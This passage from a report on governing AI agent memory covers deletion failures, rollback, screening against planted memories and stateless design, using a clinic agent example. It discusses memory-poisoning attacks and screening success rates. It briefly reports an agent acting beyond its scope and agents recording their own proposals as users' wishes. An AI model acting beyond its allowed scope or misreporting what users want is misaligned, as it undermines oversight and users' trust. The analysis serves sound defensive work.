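Deletion can fail even when no court order prevents it. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), from the Mila institute in Quebec and Mozilla, tested what happens when users ask an agent to forget or correct something. They gave each agent a series of related facts, checked that it knew them, made the request and then checked again. A deletion counted as a success only if the agent had known the fact before the request and no longer revealed it afterwards.

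The best system, the researchers' own MilaMem, carried out 47 of 100 deletion requests. Letta carried out 19, and the other three systems none. No system succeeded at more than 6 of 164 corrections, partly because the test also required agents to update other facts that depended on the corrected one. If a patient changes dentist, for instance, Wren should stop giving her the old dentist's opening hours.

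The zeros apply to these products as Goel and colleagues connected them, and a company might get better results with a different setup. Mem0 can delete individual records, but the researchers' connection to it did not offer that function. HippoRAG 2 deletes only passages that match the request word for word. A user who types "please forget my diagnosis" would still have reason to check whether the system deleted it.

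Even when MilaMem successfully deletes an entry, it only hides the entry from searches, and the text remains in a raw log. Its report to the user confirms that it hid the chosen entries, but not that it found every other mention of the same fact. The test measured what the agent could still reveal, so a hidden entry could count as a success. In their survey, Ding and colleagues similarly describe deletion in current systems as an edit to retrieval instead of an erasure.

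Hiding an entry instead of erasing it can preserve evidence during a dispute and lets a user reverse a mistaken request. But the product should use different words for hiding and erasing, and state how long the hidden copy will be kept. Users can't reliably find out what an agent has stored by asking it. In another HEAMS test, users asked agents what they had stored about a subject, and the systems scored between 66% and 84% for complete and accurate answers.

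### Rollback and repair

A rollback returns memory to an earlier state and, where possible, undoes the effects of the later one. Ding and colleagues found that rollback is the rarest capability in the life cycle of stored state. They propose that every system preserve enough information to trace which later entries and actions depended on a faulty one. They also propose that deletions extend to everything derived from the deleted item, and that no item gain authority or a wider scope as the system processes it.

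The misdirected invoice shows why restoring a backup is not enough. If the clinic restored Wren's memory from 2 February, the day before it saved the false note, it would also lose eight months of correct notes, and the $6,200 would still be in the wrong account. A selective repair would remove the false note and the profile built from it, list every payment that relied on either, and leave the other entries alone. After restoring any backup, the clinic would also have to repeat the deletions it had made since. Otherwise, if another patient had asked the clinic in June to erase her details, the February backup would bring them back.

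Rollback creates its own risk, which Ding and colleagues call a fresh attack surface. Someone who could order a rollback might restore a permission the manager had cancelled, or remove a warning Wren had saved about a fraudster. Rolling back an agent's memory therefore needs its own authorisation and log.

Ding and colleagues propose a protocol that scores both a system's answers and how it changes and recovers its stored state. In a pilot, they found that current memory software does not expose some of the information an assessor would need. A regulator could use such a protocol before approving an agent, and a deployer could repeat it during reviews.

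### Checks on what an agent saves and retrieves

Repairs are needed less often if the software prevents bad entries from affecting the agent. Goel and colleagues tested a governance layer, a separate program that screens what the memory system stores and what it passes to the agent. In one test, users prohibited the storage of a type of information, such as anything about their health. Without the layer, MilaMem could later recall up to 100% of the prohibited facts. With it, MilaMem could recall at most 15.6%, but its recall of permitted facts also fell, from 100% to 84.5%.

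Screening also helped against planted memories. Without screening, MilaMem avoided their influence in 40% of 360 attacks. Screening entries before storage raised this to 85%, and screening them at retrieval raised it to 82%. Screening before storage still failed against about a third of attacks of the type it handled worst. An organisation could reasonably require such checks, but should not treat them as a substitute for limits on what the agent can do.

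*Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026) separately studies the checks on writing to memory and reading from it. Its system, PLACE, has a component for each. When a flight's departure time changes, for example, the writing component updates the stored time and reads the database back to confirm that only the new one is active. The reading component passes an entry to the model only if it concerns the right subject, is still current and is within the scope of the question.

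The researchers tested every combination of the writing check and the reading check on a trajectory of 302 turns, using two small Qwen models. With the larger model, the memory product Mem0 scored 49% for holding the correct current state on its own and 100% with the writing check. Irrelevant history still changed the answer in 12.5% of 48 paired tests, and adding the reading check reduced that to zero. With both checks, the share of queries where the memory, the retrieved material and the answer were all correct rose from zero to 67%. The smaller model showed much the same pattern.

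These scores come from unusually favourable conditions. All the data came from four connected conversations, and the researchers supplied PLACE with a trusted account of what each user meant. Working that out is often the hardest part. Chen and colleagues found that agents recorded their own proposals as the user's wishes even when the user had ignored them. Adding the reading check to the writing check also lowered the larger model's score for correct answers from 79% to 71%. PLACE is good evidence that storage and retrieval need separate controls, but it does not yet show that a clinic could buy a system in which those controls work perfectly.

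### Keeping agents stateless by design

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by giving agents no persistent memory. Each task starts from the approved configuration. The software issues a new credential that works only for that task, such as permission to read one mailbox for ten minutes, and cancels it at the end. A false note from one patient's email cannot affect the next patient, and an attacker who compromises one run gains no lasting access. Approval also remains useful for longer, because the agents in service do not drift from the configuration the assessor tested.

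How much an agent's performance suffers without memory depends on the task. On four benchmarks in HEAMS with questions about earlier conversations, an agent without memory answered between 1% and 16% of the questions correctly, and every memory system scored at least 14 percentage points more. On a fifth, which tests whether experience helps an agent solve new problems in mathematics, science and the use of software functions, no memory system gained more than 1.33 points. That test used short, separate problems, so experience may be more useful on a project that lasts for weeks. Still, the result suggests that an organisation should ask for evidence that memory improves performance on its own task before accepting the risks.

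Agents with memory can do worse than agents without it when privacy is taken into account. Goel and colleagues also had agents write messages that called for some of a user's stored details but not others. The five memory systems without screening produced helpful messages 75% to 95% of the time, but revealed something inappropriate in 58% to 72% of tasks. An agent without memory was helpful only 34% of the time, but revealed something inappropriate in only 3% of tasks. Its messages were both helpful and free of inappropriate disclosures 33% of the time, compared with 31% for the best of the five unscreened systems and 46% for MilaMem with a screen on retrieval.

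An agent with no memory of earlier tasks can still cause serious trouble within a single task, as happened in the runs that Anthropic investigated. Within a run, an agent's own recent actions can influence it much as stored memory would. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of re-runs if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if three more turns had followed. Organisations therefore also need to limit how long a task can run and what its credential allows.

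A stateless agent also cannot notice a pattern across tasks. Someone could ask Wren for a different detail of a patient's life every day for a week, and each request might look harmless. A separate monitor with access to the logs could detect the pattern, but the organisation would then have to protect the memory held in the monitor instead of the agent. Users can also keep memory outside the agent by saving a file of instructions and pasting it into every new session, and nobody reviews that file.

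For many jobs, an agent can consult records that people already maintain. Wren could look up the dental laboratory's bank account in the clinic's accounting system for every payment rather than remember it, under a rule that only the manager can change the number. A patient's allergies belong in her medical file, where a dentist can correct them and a dated history shows who did. Wren would forget that the laboratory likes short emails, but this would matter little to the clinic. Someone who relies on a personal agent through a long illness would lose far more, because official records leave out much of what helps them, such as which explanations they understood and what they have already tried. Memory is probably worth having for that person, with screening of what enters and leaves it, a deletion function that really erases, and somebody who reviews what the agent has stored.
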